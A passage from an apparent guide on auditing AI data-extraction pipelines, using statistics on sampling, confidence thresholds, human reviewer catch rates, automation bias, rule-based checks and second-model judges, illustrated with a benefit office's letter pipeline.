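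The measurements were doubtful too. Inspectors used ultrasound to estimate how far each bar extended into its coupler. The required length was 40 mm. Young Post reported that when police checked some bars with a ruler, they found 39 to 40 mm, whereas ultrasound had given 28.79 to 34.91 mm. The government and the company responded by accepting any ultrasound reading of at least 37 mm. If the two sets of figures refer to the same bars, that 3 mm allowance was too small, because every ultrasound reading was at least 4 mm too low.

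Experts also disagreed about the statistics. Mike Glover, an engineer called by the rail company, estimated that 88% of connections in the ordinary joints were sound, while the official calculation implied roughly 65%. The official approach did not count a partly engaged bar, but Glover and two other engineers thought that seven engaged threads, or about 32 mm, were strong enough. In another type of joint, where both sides of the coupler mattered, the official defect rate was 68.3%. Engineers applied that rate to one area of the station that nobody had opened, assuming the work there was similar.

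Hartmann and Hansford did not need to settle every dispute. Three of the four engineers in the final hearings considered the station safe as built, and all four agreed that it would be safe after some strengthening. They could agree on this despite an uncertain defect rate because the structure had spare capacity.

### What a sample takes for granted

Sampling works well for concrete because its strength can be measured, the mix stays fairly stable and defects are not too closely linked. Each of these assumptions may not hold for a model's outputs and should be checked.

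An address is easy to check if the scan is legible, but clerks make mistakes too. If a clerk misreads 0.5% of values, a perfect model will appear to make 15 errors in 3,000 values. A second person who reviews each disagreement will remove most of these false errors, but won't catch cases where the clerk and the model made the same mistake. Urgency is harder to check because careful readers may disagree about it, so the office needs a written definition and two readers who judge each letter separately, without seeing the model's answer.

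If the letters are already in the holding table and the sample is random, the binomial bound holds for today's batch even if today's post differs greatly from yesterday's. It holds only for that batch, because the component or the mix of letters may change.

The assumption that a model most clearly breaks is that defects are independent. If a model cannot read a hospital's new letterhead, it may fail on every letter from that hospital. A random sample of today's letters still gives a fair estimate of today's error rate, but a clean record from before the letterhead changed does not show that the model can read the new one. The office therefore has to keep sampling, even after months without a fault, and include some letters from each major sender or type of form.

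### Correcting a total with a small sample

An audit sample can also correct the statistics an office produces from its pipeline. Suppose the model labels 40,000 of a month's 500,000 letters, or 8%, as being about debt. The manager wants to know the true share, but staff have time to read only 1,000 letters.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that uses both sources. It makes no assumptions about how the model works or how good it is. For an average, *PERRY* (2025), a paper on a related statistical problem, gives the formula as

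θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*Xⱼ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − *f*(*Xᵢ*))

The first term is the average of the model's labels *f* over all *N* letters, where a label is 1 for debt and 0 for anything else. The second is the average difference between the human label *Y* and the model's label over the *n* letters that people read.

In the sample of 1,000, the readers find 35 debt letters that the model missed and 10 that it wrongly labelled as debt. The average difference is (35 − 10)/1,000, or 2.5 percentage points. The corrected share is 8% + 2.5% = 10.5%, or about 52,500 letters.

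The remaining uncertainty comes from the second term. Its variance per letter is 45/1,000 − 0.025² ≈ 0.044, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.3 points. The human labels alone would also give 10.5%, but with a margin of ±1.9 points. To match the combined method without the model's labels, readers would need to label about 2,100 letters instead of 1,000. The model's labels therefore roughly halve the reading required, even though they were wrong on average.

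If the model disagreed with the readers on more than about 9.5% of these letters, the margin would be wider than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of one gives the original method, and a weight of zero uses only the human labels.

The method still depends on a random sample and accurate human labels. Researchers have tried to replace the labels by comparing several models. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) allows each model to be biased, but requires the models' errors to be independent given the true answer and some known features of the document. That is hard to guarantee when all the models receive the same truncated letter. Gun's four models, for instance, missed the same loan conditions because they shared a faulty pipeline rule.

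### Wrong conclusions from uncorrected labels

A total can be correct even when comparisons between groups are wrong. Suppose a model overstates the share of debt letters by two points in the north and understates it by two points in the south. If both regions send the same number of letters, the national figure is right, but the difference between the regions is wrong by four points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that, in general, for two groups of equal size, errors of +δ/2 in one and −δ/2 in the other cancel overall but shift the estimated difference by δ. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that the result may also depend on which model did the labelling, because models make different kinds of errors.

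The largest test of how often this matters comes from the social sciences. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. In most of these cases, the analysis missed a real effect.

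Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling errors, but better labels might reduce the risk less than expected. Labelling accuracy accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain, and the wording of the instructions for less than 1%. The strongest predictor was how close a result lay to the threshold for statistical significance, because even a few wrong labels can move a close result across it. An office runs a similar risk whenever it acts on a small change in a monthly chart.

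Even a small number of human labels helped. With 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers would have reported a non-existent effect about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false findings to the intended level, but with accurate margins of error, the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. An office can use a small audit to avoid announcing a false trend, but the audit may be too small to confirm a real one.

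*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examines how one such error arises. A 7-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards, labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. It was almost always right when it labelled a job as remote, so the usual check of flagged items would have shown high precision. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs.

The model tended to recognise remote jobs when a short advertisement said so at the top, and to miss them when a long one mentioned it only once. Long advertisements were more often for better-paid jobs, so these misses lowered the average pay of the group labelled remote and raised that of the other group. With the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs. After correction, the figure was about 15%.

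More data would not have helped, because it would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. In 200 resampled datasets of the same size, the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the true value. Farahat found that about two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed.

An office could make the same mistake if it compared the benefits of people who write urgent letters with those of everyone else. If the model mainly missed long urgent letters, and people with complicated cases wrote longer ones, the comparison would be biased even if nearly every flag was correct. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested models on online conversations and found such distortions even when the models' labels closely matched human ones. Correcting for overall error rates did not remove the distortions, because they depended on where in a conversation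 the errors occurred.

Farahat audited both groups, concentrating the reading where missed remote jobs were likely, and corrected each type of job separately. The readers could not see the salary, which seems to have mattered. When one person read with the salary in view, the judgements about remote work followed pay about three times as closely, although the difference was not conclusive. The evidence comes from one dataset and one small model, and an AI assistant first read the audited advertisements before Farahat settled every label. For the letter pipeline, the equivalent is to hide the benefit amount and the model's flag from the clerk, and to include plenty of long, unflagged letters in the sample.

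## Which outputs should a person review, and does the review work?

An audit sample shows how many values are wrong, but it leaves most of the wrong ones in the records because nobody reads the letters outside the sample. To correct individual values, an office has to choose which ones a person should review. Many document systems base the choice on a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for each extracted value. The pipeline accepts values that score above a threshold and queues the rest for review.

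*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind for insurance claims. The model has to cite evidence from the file for each value, and confidence scores flag uncertain values. The researchers acknowledge that a coherent but wrong answer can still get through. They add that anyone who uses such a system should compare its scores with its actual accuracy, since a score of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that nine in ten such values are right.

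### How a threshold divides the work

Coverage is the share of values the pipeline accepts without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those values. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and saves labour, but it usually raises selective risk too.

To choose a threshold, the office needs a sample with ground truth. Suppose clerks check 4,000 random values from the letter pipeline and find 40 wrong, and the office wants at most 0.5% of accepted values to be wrong. A common rule picks the lowest threshold at which

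(1 + wrong values accepted) / (1 + values accepted) ≤ target

The added ones stop a handful of lucky values from passing. Even with no errors, this target requires at least 199 accepted values.

| Threshold | Values accepted | Coverage | Wrong among them | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,400 | 60% | 2 | 0.12% |
| 0.95 | 3,400 | 85% | 7 | 0.24% |
| 0.90 | 3,600 | 90% | 10 | 0.31% |
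| 0.80 | 3,800 | 95% | 19 | 0.53% |
| None | 4,000 | 100% | 40 | 1.02% |

The office sets the threshold at 0.90. Of the 125,000 values a day, 12,500 go to the queue, and about 940 of those are wrong. The other 112,500 go straight into the records with about 310 errors. The design is appealing because the queue holds a tenth of the values but three quarters of the errors.

### A test on 800 receipts

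Gurram tested whether such thresholds work as claimed on real documents. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 values from 800 receipts, and only 49% were correct. The confidence score combined several clues, including the model's stated confidence, how consistent its answers were over three runs, and whether the value appeared in the document. For this last clue, a bare "2" that matched eight places on a receipt got an eighth of the credit given to a value that matched only one.

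Gurram randomly split the receipts into two halves, set the threshold on one half and measured the selective risk on the other. He did this 40 times with a target of 10% and found that the usual procedure could fail in three ways.

One cause was that errors cluster by receipt, with a design effect of about two. In an earlier set of 6,901 values, the selective risk (the error rate among accepted values) averaged 10.5% and exceeded the target in half of the splits.

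A more serious failure came from using the same data to build the score and to set the threshold. A flexible scoring model partly memorises which values in its training data were wrong, so it performs better on that data than on new receipts. With the shared data, the system accepted 41.6% of values, but 12.7% of those accepted were wrong, and it missed the target in 95% of the splits. When Gurram used separate receipts for the two steps, the share of values accepted fell to 26.6%, and the share of those that were wrong fell to 9.2%.

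The last problem was tied scores. A software fault had skipped one of the clues, which cut the number of distinct scores from 1,702 to 257. A threshold must accept all the values with the same score or none of them. The smallest group it could accept contained 245 values, 11.4% of them wrong, so no threshold could meet the target with confidence.

After fixing these problems, Gurram compared guarantees of different strength:

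| What the method guarantees at a 10% target | Coverage | Selective risk | Splits over the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is within the target on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| The same, with a simpler score and separate thresholds for three groups | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| 90% confidence for each group, if errors are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, adjusted for errors that cluster by receipt | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
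| 90% confidence, with the receipt as the unit | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The method in the top row meets its guarantee even though it exceeds the target almost half the time, because the guarantee covers only the average over many possible samples. Gurram's figures imply that the risk varied by roughly two percentage points from split to split, so with an average of 9.6%, many splits were bound to exceed 10%. An office normally draws one labelled sample and sets one threshold, so it may be using one of the splits that exceed the target without knowing it.

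The method in the bottom row relies on the most realistic assumption, that whole receipts are independent of one another, but it is barely usable. It accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits. When Gurram also kept the data for the score and the threshold fully separate, coverage fell to 0.6%.

Three people then judged 149 accepted values without seeing the earlier verdicts and found two wrong, or 1.3%. Gurram attributes the gap between this and the 10% target to strict automatic marking, because 21% of the supposed errors on receipts turned out to be correct. Correcting for that alone would lower a risk of 9.7% only to about 7.7%, so the share of supposed errors that were actually correct was probably much higher among accepted values than among the rest. The audit is reassuring about the receipts, but it also shows that a threshold depends heavily on the labels used to set it.

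The study has other limits. Gurram works for Zasti AI and released the software he tested. The model read text that other software had already recognised, not images of the receipts. The strictest method achieved useful coverage only on this one difficult collection. Results also varied with the model and the documents. The on-average method accepted 49.1% of values on a set of forms, but only 16.7% on receipts read by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

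A benefit office would also need a much lower target than 10%. By the rule of three, it would have to check 600 independent accepted values and find no errors to show that at most 0.5% are wrong. With a design effect of two, it would have to check about 1,200.

### Do reviewers catch the errors in front of them?

When ProPublica questioned the contract script at Veterans Affairs, the department replied that its staff had reviewed the results. Such a reply gives little assurance unless someone has measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

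*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large experiment. It showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by AI, and asked them whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted mistakes of the kinds that language models make.

| Planted error | Share of participants who caught it |
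|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong row or column | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the written rules for the task | 31% |

If these rates held in the letter pipeline, reviewers would catch about four in five misread house numbers but fewer than a third of the mistakes that depend on a definition, such as what counts as urgent. Reviewers can also reject correct answers. When a correct figure depended on a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions, only 21% of reviewers recognised it as correct.

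Participants took an average of 71 seconds for each of the first three tables and 48 seconds for each later one. They spent no longer on wrong figures than on right ones. Half of them had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and this group rejected fewer figures, whether the figures were wrong or right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

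Because every participant saw a suggested figure, the experiment measures how many errors people catch but not how much the suggestions misled them. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, a far higher share than in most review queues.

### Seeing the model's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

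The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

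That comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done on the same images without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline. The same article reports that people defer to the system more when an answer is harder to verify, and that showing the system's reasons does not reliably help.

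Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. Of the nine, three had participants and tasks similar to those four and found much weaker effects, while five used online workers with no stake in the outcome. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists usually noticed when the model had made something up.

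Direct evidence on extraction also favours review. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of collecting 9,341 data items from 63 studies for systematic reviews. When a model extracted the data and a person verified it, 9.0% of items were wrong, against 11.0% when people did all the work. Major error rates were similar, at 2.5% and 2.7%, and using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The models were Claude versions 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones might do better.

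Review can therefore work well when knowledgeable people have enough time and a reason to care. A clerk approving thousands of scattered values has a different job, and none of these studies shows how well people do it.

Both methods in Gartlehner's study most often failed by missing an item altogether. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how often people notice omissions. Twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 61.8%. The review study in *CARE* (2026) had only three clinicians, who found 50.4% of the omissions in summaries when they had the source document beside them. Fox and colleagues call that figure an optimistic upper bound.

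### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a simple model of checking to explain why people might look less carefully as AI improves. A reviewer should keep looking only while the expected benefit is worth the time. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error that is there, *c* the later cost of missing it and *R* the cost of fixing it now. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

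q† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 0.85%. Above this cutoff, *q*†, the best checking time is κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q* is the true error rate and κ is the five minutes it takes to find an error. A reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on a draft with a 10% chance of an error, but less than a minute if the chance is 1%.

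In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A better model speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, because the reviewer responds by checking less. If the true error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%, the reviewer stops after less than a minute and lets through about 8.5%, ten times as many.

Lijo tested whether a reviewer checks less when it expects fewer errors, using an AI reviewer rather than people. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that the draft briefs contained a tenth of their actual errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. People may behave differently, but the same risk is plausible in a queue where more than 90% of values are correct. A clerk who has approved a few hundred correct values may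 expect the next to be correct too.

### How many people the queue needs

As before, suppose it takes 40 seconds to open a letter and four seconds to check a field. If the 12,500 queued values all come from different letters, checking them takes about 153 hours a day, or 20 people working seven and a half hours each. Checking every field in every letter would take 417 hours. Reviewing a tenth of the values takes more than a third of the time needed to check them all, because most of the time goes into opening letters. If each of these letters contains two queued values, the work falls to 83 hours, or 11 people.

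If the office assigns only six people, they have 13 seconds per value, less than a third of the time needed to open the letter. They can keep up only by approving values that look reasonable, which repeats the format check those values have already passed.

Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, argues that an organisation should state its review capacity as a number, alongside the volume of output, so that an auditor can test it. She warns that EU and US rules both rely on human oversight, and that this reliance is misplaced without such a number. US bridge inspection rules, for example, require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take part throughout the inspection. A comparable rule for the letter pipeline could require a trained reviewer to open the scan of every queued letter, and limit the number of letters per shift.

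The number of errors left in the records depends heavily on the reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong values they correct:

| Catch rate | Corrected a day | Missed in the queue | Accepted without review | Total left in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 940 | 0 | 310 | 310 |
| 80% | 750 | 190 | 310 | 500 |
| 50% | 470 | 470 | 310 | 780 |
| 30% | 280 | 660 | 310 | 970 |

At 30%, the pipeline has 20 reviewers and still leaves more than three quarters of the original 1,250 errors in place.

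*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the same dependence in a simulation of the main US food benefit. The basic version assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of those flagged. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if either rate was lowered to 60%. The result was the same for both changes because the share of detectable errors corrected is the product of the two rates, 48% in either case. More jurisdictions met the target when staff also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases.

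Each field should have its own threshold, because correcting an error is worth more review time in some fields than in others. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 for every field adds 6,250 values a day to the queue, of which about 94 are wrong. With a catch rate of 80%, reviewers would correct 75 of them in 76 hours. An hour of work per correction may be worthwhile for a bank account number, but hardly for the date on a letter.

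### Making the review stronger

Changing how people review may be cheaper. In a blind second reading, the reviewer types the value from the scan without seeing the model's answer, and software compares the two. The reviewer can't lean on the model's answer, and disagreeing with it takes no more effort than agreeing. This removes the incentive that discouraged corrections in Beck's experiment.

Suppose typing adds six seconds per value, or 21 hours a day, and people misread 2% of these difficult values. A second reviewer would settle roughly 1,200 disagreements, which takes another 15 hours. If the catch rate rises from 80% to 98%, the office corrects about 170 more values a day, or one for every 13 minutes of added work. The gain would be smaller in practice, because both the person and the model may misread a smudged 1 as a 7. None of the experiments above compares blind entry with simple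 approval, so an office should try both on its own letters before choosing.

Where blind entry is too slow, a direct link to the evidence can help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on court files from debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. An AI tool gave reviewers its findings with citations to the file. Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than 25%. Reviewers made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address and 62% fewer about the balance of the debt. But a link to one line can draw attention away from the rest of the page, so links are a poor way to find omissions.

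Samsami also cites research in which slowing people down reduced their reliance on AI. The letter pipeline could show the "approve" button only after the reviewer has opened the scan. It should also record the time spent on each value, because a clerk who approves one every three seconds cannot be reading the letters. A long time is weaker evidence of careful review, since participants in Beck's experiment spent nearly a minute on each table and still missed many errors.

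The best evidence of whether review works is the catch rate, the share of the model's errors that reviewers correct. Suppose reviewers correct 750 values one day and approve the other 11,750. A colleague then reads a random 400 of the approved items without seeing the model's answers and finds that six of the answers were wrong. That suggests reviewers missed about 176 errors, for a catch rate of 750/(750 + 176), or 81%. With only six errors in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 92%, so the office should combine several days' results. The next section covers planted test items, another way to measure the catch rate.

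### Errors that never reach the queue

Reviewers in the letter pipeline see only the values whose confidence scores fall below the threshold. They would find many errors among these, but even perfect reviewers would leave about 310 wrong values a day, because those values scored above the threshold.

Review based on the model's confidence is especially likely to miss some faults. If a photocopier prints a sharp 8 in place of a 6, the copy shows no sign of the error. If the software passes on only page one, the model can correctly give that page a high confidence score and miss the request for help on page three. Running the model three times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. When the model omits a value, there may be no score and nothing to put in the review queue.

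The office also needs random audits of accepted values, because reviewing the queue cannot reveal errors among them. Reviewers learn that 7.5% of queued values are wrong, but they can't infer the error rate among accepted values from that figure. Without audits, the office could mistake a decline for an improvement. If a new version of the model gives higher scores to the same wrong answers, the queue gets shorter and reviewers find fewer mistakes, while more errors enter the records unreviewed.

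## What can be checked automatically?

Even with perfect reviewers, about 310 wrong values a day would enter the letter pipeline's records unread. Software can test every value at almost no cost, so an office should know what such tests can catch before it hires more reviewers.

Suppose the woman who moved to 14 Mill Lane sends a two-page letter. The first page gives her name, reference number, old and new addresses, and new bank account number, 41725034. On the second page she writes that she has had no money for food since Friday. The pipeline returns 74 Mill Lane and account number 41275034, with two digits swapped. It doesn't flag the letter as urgent, because the software passed on only the first page.

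The table lists eight kinds of check, roughly from the least to the most they can prove about an output.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type rules | The output has the right form | Empty fields, impossible dates | Wrong values in valid form |
| Agreement between fields | The values don't contradict one another | An address outside its postcode | Errors in fields that no rule covers |
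| Match to a quotation | The value is in the text the model received | Invented or miscopied values | Misread scans, omissions |
| Independent record | Another source has the same value | Wrong reference numbers, houses that don't exist | New facts that no record holds yet |
| Control totals | Nothing dropped out on the way | Truncated input, crashes stored as zero | Wrong values |
| Shifts in the mix | Today's batch resembles earlier ones | Sudden faults in bulk, such as a new keyword rule | Steady errors |
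| Second model as judge | Another model accepts the value | Wrong meaning, wrong category | Errors that both models make |
| Planted items | The other checks catch a known share of errors | Weak spots in any of them | Faults nobody thought to plant |

### Rules about form

Many pipelines pass results along as JSON, a text format with named fields, and the simplest check is whether the next program can read the file. A file can pass this check and still be incomplete. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned synthetic logs of industrial shifts into summaries for the next crew and for compliance staff. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, the list of sections that later systems needed. Some sections were missing and others were empty, so a crew would have found no record of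 events or unfinished tasks. The people who had read the summaries had noticed nothing wrong.

A rule that requires each section to have some content would catch this fault but not a wrong value. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models produced valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% on text and 67.2% on images. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports one domain where 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content test.

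Developers can also force a model to produce valid output by blocking any character that would break a template. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a system that uses this method when turning written rules, such as "doctors may read patient records", into rules a computer can enforce. The share of usable outputs rose from 95.5% to 100%, but the share that exactly matched the reference answers rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%. Every output from a pipeline built this way passes the format check, so passing is no evidence that the content is correct.

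Some format rules are much stronger. Most British banks issue account numbers that have to pass an arithmetic test, which house numbers don't have. In a simplified version, a program multiplies the eight digits by 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1, and the total must be divisible by 11. The woman's real number gives 121, which passes, and the swapped one gives 116, which fails. Swapping two different neighbouring digits changes the total by the difference between them, which is never more than 9, so the test catches every such swap. It also catches any misreading of a single digit.

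Rules tend to work best on the fields where models already do well. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a model extracting data from ultrasound reports got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, and rules could detect most of the errors in those fields. The model got only 77.3% of categories and 80.0% of text fields right, and its wrong answers there were well formed, which makes them harder for rules to detect.

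### Do the values fit together?

Kriesel noticed the photocopier's errors because a large room was labelled with a small area. A program can check every letter for similar contradictions. It can reject a letter dated next month, or a "change of address" with no address in it. If the woman gave her postcode, it can check whether that postcode includes 74 Mill Lane.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested 15 accounting rules on the accounts of 43 large US companies, where many figures have to agree. Panda planted one error in each test copy. The rules raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the errors. They found every mismatch between one financial statement and another, but only 14% of the inconsistencies between years. At the strictest setting, detection depended on whether a rule covered the figure and hardly at all on the size of the error.

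Adding rules can create false alarms. With 30 rules the program caught every error, but it also flagged every correct set of accounts, because the statements left out items that the extra sums needed. Similarly, in the letter pipeline, a rule that the address must match the one on file would catch 74 Mill Lane but also flag everyone who has really moved. The pipeline should automatically block a letter only if it breaks a rule that always holds.

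### Matching a value to the letter

The pipeline can require the model to quote the line that each value came from. A program then checks that the line appears in the letter's text and that the value appears in the line. This catches the error if the model writes 74 where the text has 14. But if the text recognition software had already misread 14 as 74, the check passes, because it only compares the model's output with the text the model received.

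The woman's old address would also pass, because it is in the letter. The check would also miss an overlooked bank account, because there is no value to match. It can also reject a correct value, for example when a line break splits the address. The office should then send that one value to a reviewer and keep the rest, whereas the rule in Gun's study discarded a whole response if one quotation failed.

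It may be better not to let the model write the value at all. When Microsoft rebuilt its prototype, the developers checked whether each output field's value already existed in the log. More than half the fields had values that did, and ordinary software now copies them. The model decides only what needs judgement, such as which section an entry belongs in. If it returns its own version of a copied value, the system keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

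Letters mostly lack the labelled fields that shift logs have, so software could copy less from them on its own. But the model could mark where the new address appears in a letter and leave the copying to software. That would rule out copying errors, though the model could still mark the wrong address.

### Comparing with another record

A national address list would show that 74 Mill Lane is wrong if the lane had only 40 houses, but not if it had 90. British banks can compare a payee's name with the name on an account, which would probably reveal the swapped digits even without the arithmetic test. The case file can confirm that the name and reference number belong together.

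The record used to check the model's output has to be independent. If the same pipeline filled in the case file last month, a match may mean only that the model has misread the same person's handwriting twice. People also usually write to report something new, so the fact that most needs checking is often one that no other record contains.

### Counting what goes in and what comes out

A control total is a figure that software calculates before and after a step to check that nothing has gone missing. For 25,000 scanned letters, the numbers of results, rejections and failures must add up to 25,000.

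That total would not help the woman, because one letter went in and one result came out. A page count would, because the scanner recorded two pages and the model received only one. The program can then stop the letter before anyone relies on the absence of a flag. A character count would have exposed the truncated contracts at Veterans Affairs in the same way.

Control totals work only if the software records failures as failures. After the redesign, only 47% of Microsoft's test summaries met the data contract. The developers checked the logs behind the failed summaries and found that in every log the operator had recorded no system conditions. The software had therefore left sections empty, and a reader could not have told a quiet shift from a fault. The developers made the software state what it had examined and that it had found nothing. This and similar fixes raised the share to 73% and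 then 100%, although the test used only 15 logs. The letter pipeline likewise needs separate entries for "checked, not urgent" and "not checked".

### Watching for shifts in the mix

The letter pipeline flags about 654 letters a day as urgent. If letters arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 25 (√(25,000 × 0.026 × 0.974)), so nearly every normal day should have between 580 and 730 flags. A day with 300 would warrant an immediate search for the cause.

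Smaller faults take longer to show. If the urgency check stops working on one of ten servers, the daily count falls by about 65, to 589, which is still within the normal range. Over five days, the total is about 327 below normal, nearly six times its standard deviation of 56. Comparing the servers would reveal the fault on the first day, because one of them would have flagged nothing.

Real post varies more than this calculation assumes. Mondays are busy, and a rise in rents may bring more letters about debt. The limits should therefore be based on several months of the office's own figures. Even then, an alarm is only a reason to investigate. The same program should also list the most frequent values in each field, to catch repeats like the $34 million contracts at Veterans Affairs.

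Like the batch gate, monitoring misses steady errors. It also misses errors that cancel out, such as when 50 debt letters are labelled as changes of address and 50 changes of address are labelled as debt letters.

### A second model as judge

None of these checks can establish whether a letter is about debt. To check meaning, developers increasingly use a second model, or the same model in a separate session, to judge the output.

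In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, Han and Jalagam (2025) tested a grading model on metadata extracted from contracts at the cloud storage company Box. The grading model received the contract and the extractor's answers, and could correct them. Its answers matched ground truth 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the extractor. On hard cases, the figures were 76.6% and 61.1%.

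Less encouragingly, their grader agreed with the extractor 86.3% of the time, although the extractor was right in only 73.3% of cases. If a match means the same value, the two agreed on a wrong answer in at least 13.0% of cases (86.3 − 73.3). The extractor was wrong in 26.7% of cases, so at least 48% of its errors would have passed the grader unchanged.

Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) got a far worse result in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*. They planted 39 errors in data that a person had extracted from ten documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found two of them when asked to compare the data with the documents. It also cited page numbers for two planted sentences that were not in the documents. The test dates from autumn 2024, and the model had to check many items in five documents at a time.

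Asking a newer model narrower questions worked much better. Habib and colleagues turned each extracted rule back into an English sentence and asked a model whether the original sentence stated it. The model caught 94.6% of 650 planted errors. Of the 120 rules that gave access to more than the text allowed, it caught 109, while tests of the rules' structure caught 11.

The system's own mistakes were harder to find. A person would have had to check 10.5% of the 714 sentences to find 26 of the 31 with real errors, and the judge alone did not find all 26. In 18 of the 31, the extractor had failed to record a permission or duty as such, so the judge had no rule to assess. Simple programmed checks, such as looking for "must" in a sentence that had produced no duty, caught most of these errors.

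A judge can also fail by objecting to almost everything. Panda gave the company accounts to 14 models, and nine of them flagged 95% to 100% of the correct ones. This was partly because his instructions listed simplified sums that the shortened accounts could not satisfy. In 39 of one model's 41 false alarms, he found that the arithmetic was right but the model had treated items missing from the page as errors.

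Even a modest false-alarm rate would create a lot of reading in the letter pipeline. The judge in Habib's study flagged 4.5% of correct rules. At that study's detection and false-alarm rates, a judge would flag about 1,180 of the day's 1,250 wrong values, along with 5,570 correct ones. That is about half as many items as in the review queue based on confidence scores, and it includes more of the errors. Letters may well be harder to judge than short policy sentences, so the office would have to measure both rates on its own letters.

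The judge would probably detect the woman's swapped digits, but it could not detect her plea for help if it received only the first page. If a letter contains a sentence that one model treats as an instruction, the judge also receives that sentence and might treat it the same way.

### Why two models miss the same error

If two models each misread 1% of addresses and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one letter in 10,000. Models are not that independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as

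*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both rates equal *p*, the share of the first model's errors that the second also gets wrong is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). When errors are rare, that share is almost the same as the correlation itself.

| Correlation | First model's errors that the second also gets wrong | Addresses a day that both get wrong |
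|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 27 |
| 0.25 | 26% | 64 |
| 0.39 | 40% | 99 |
| 1 | 100% | 250 |

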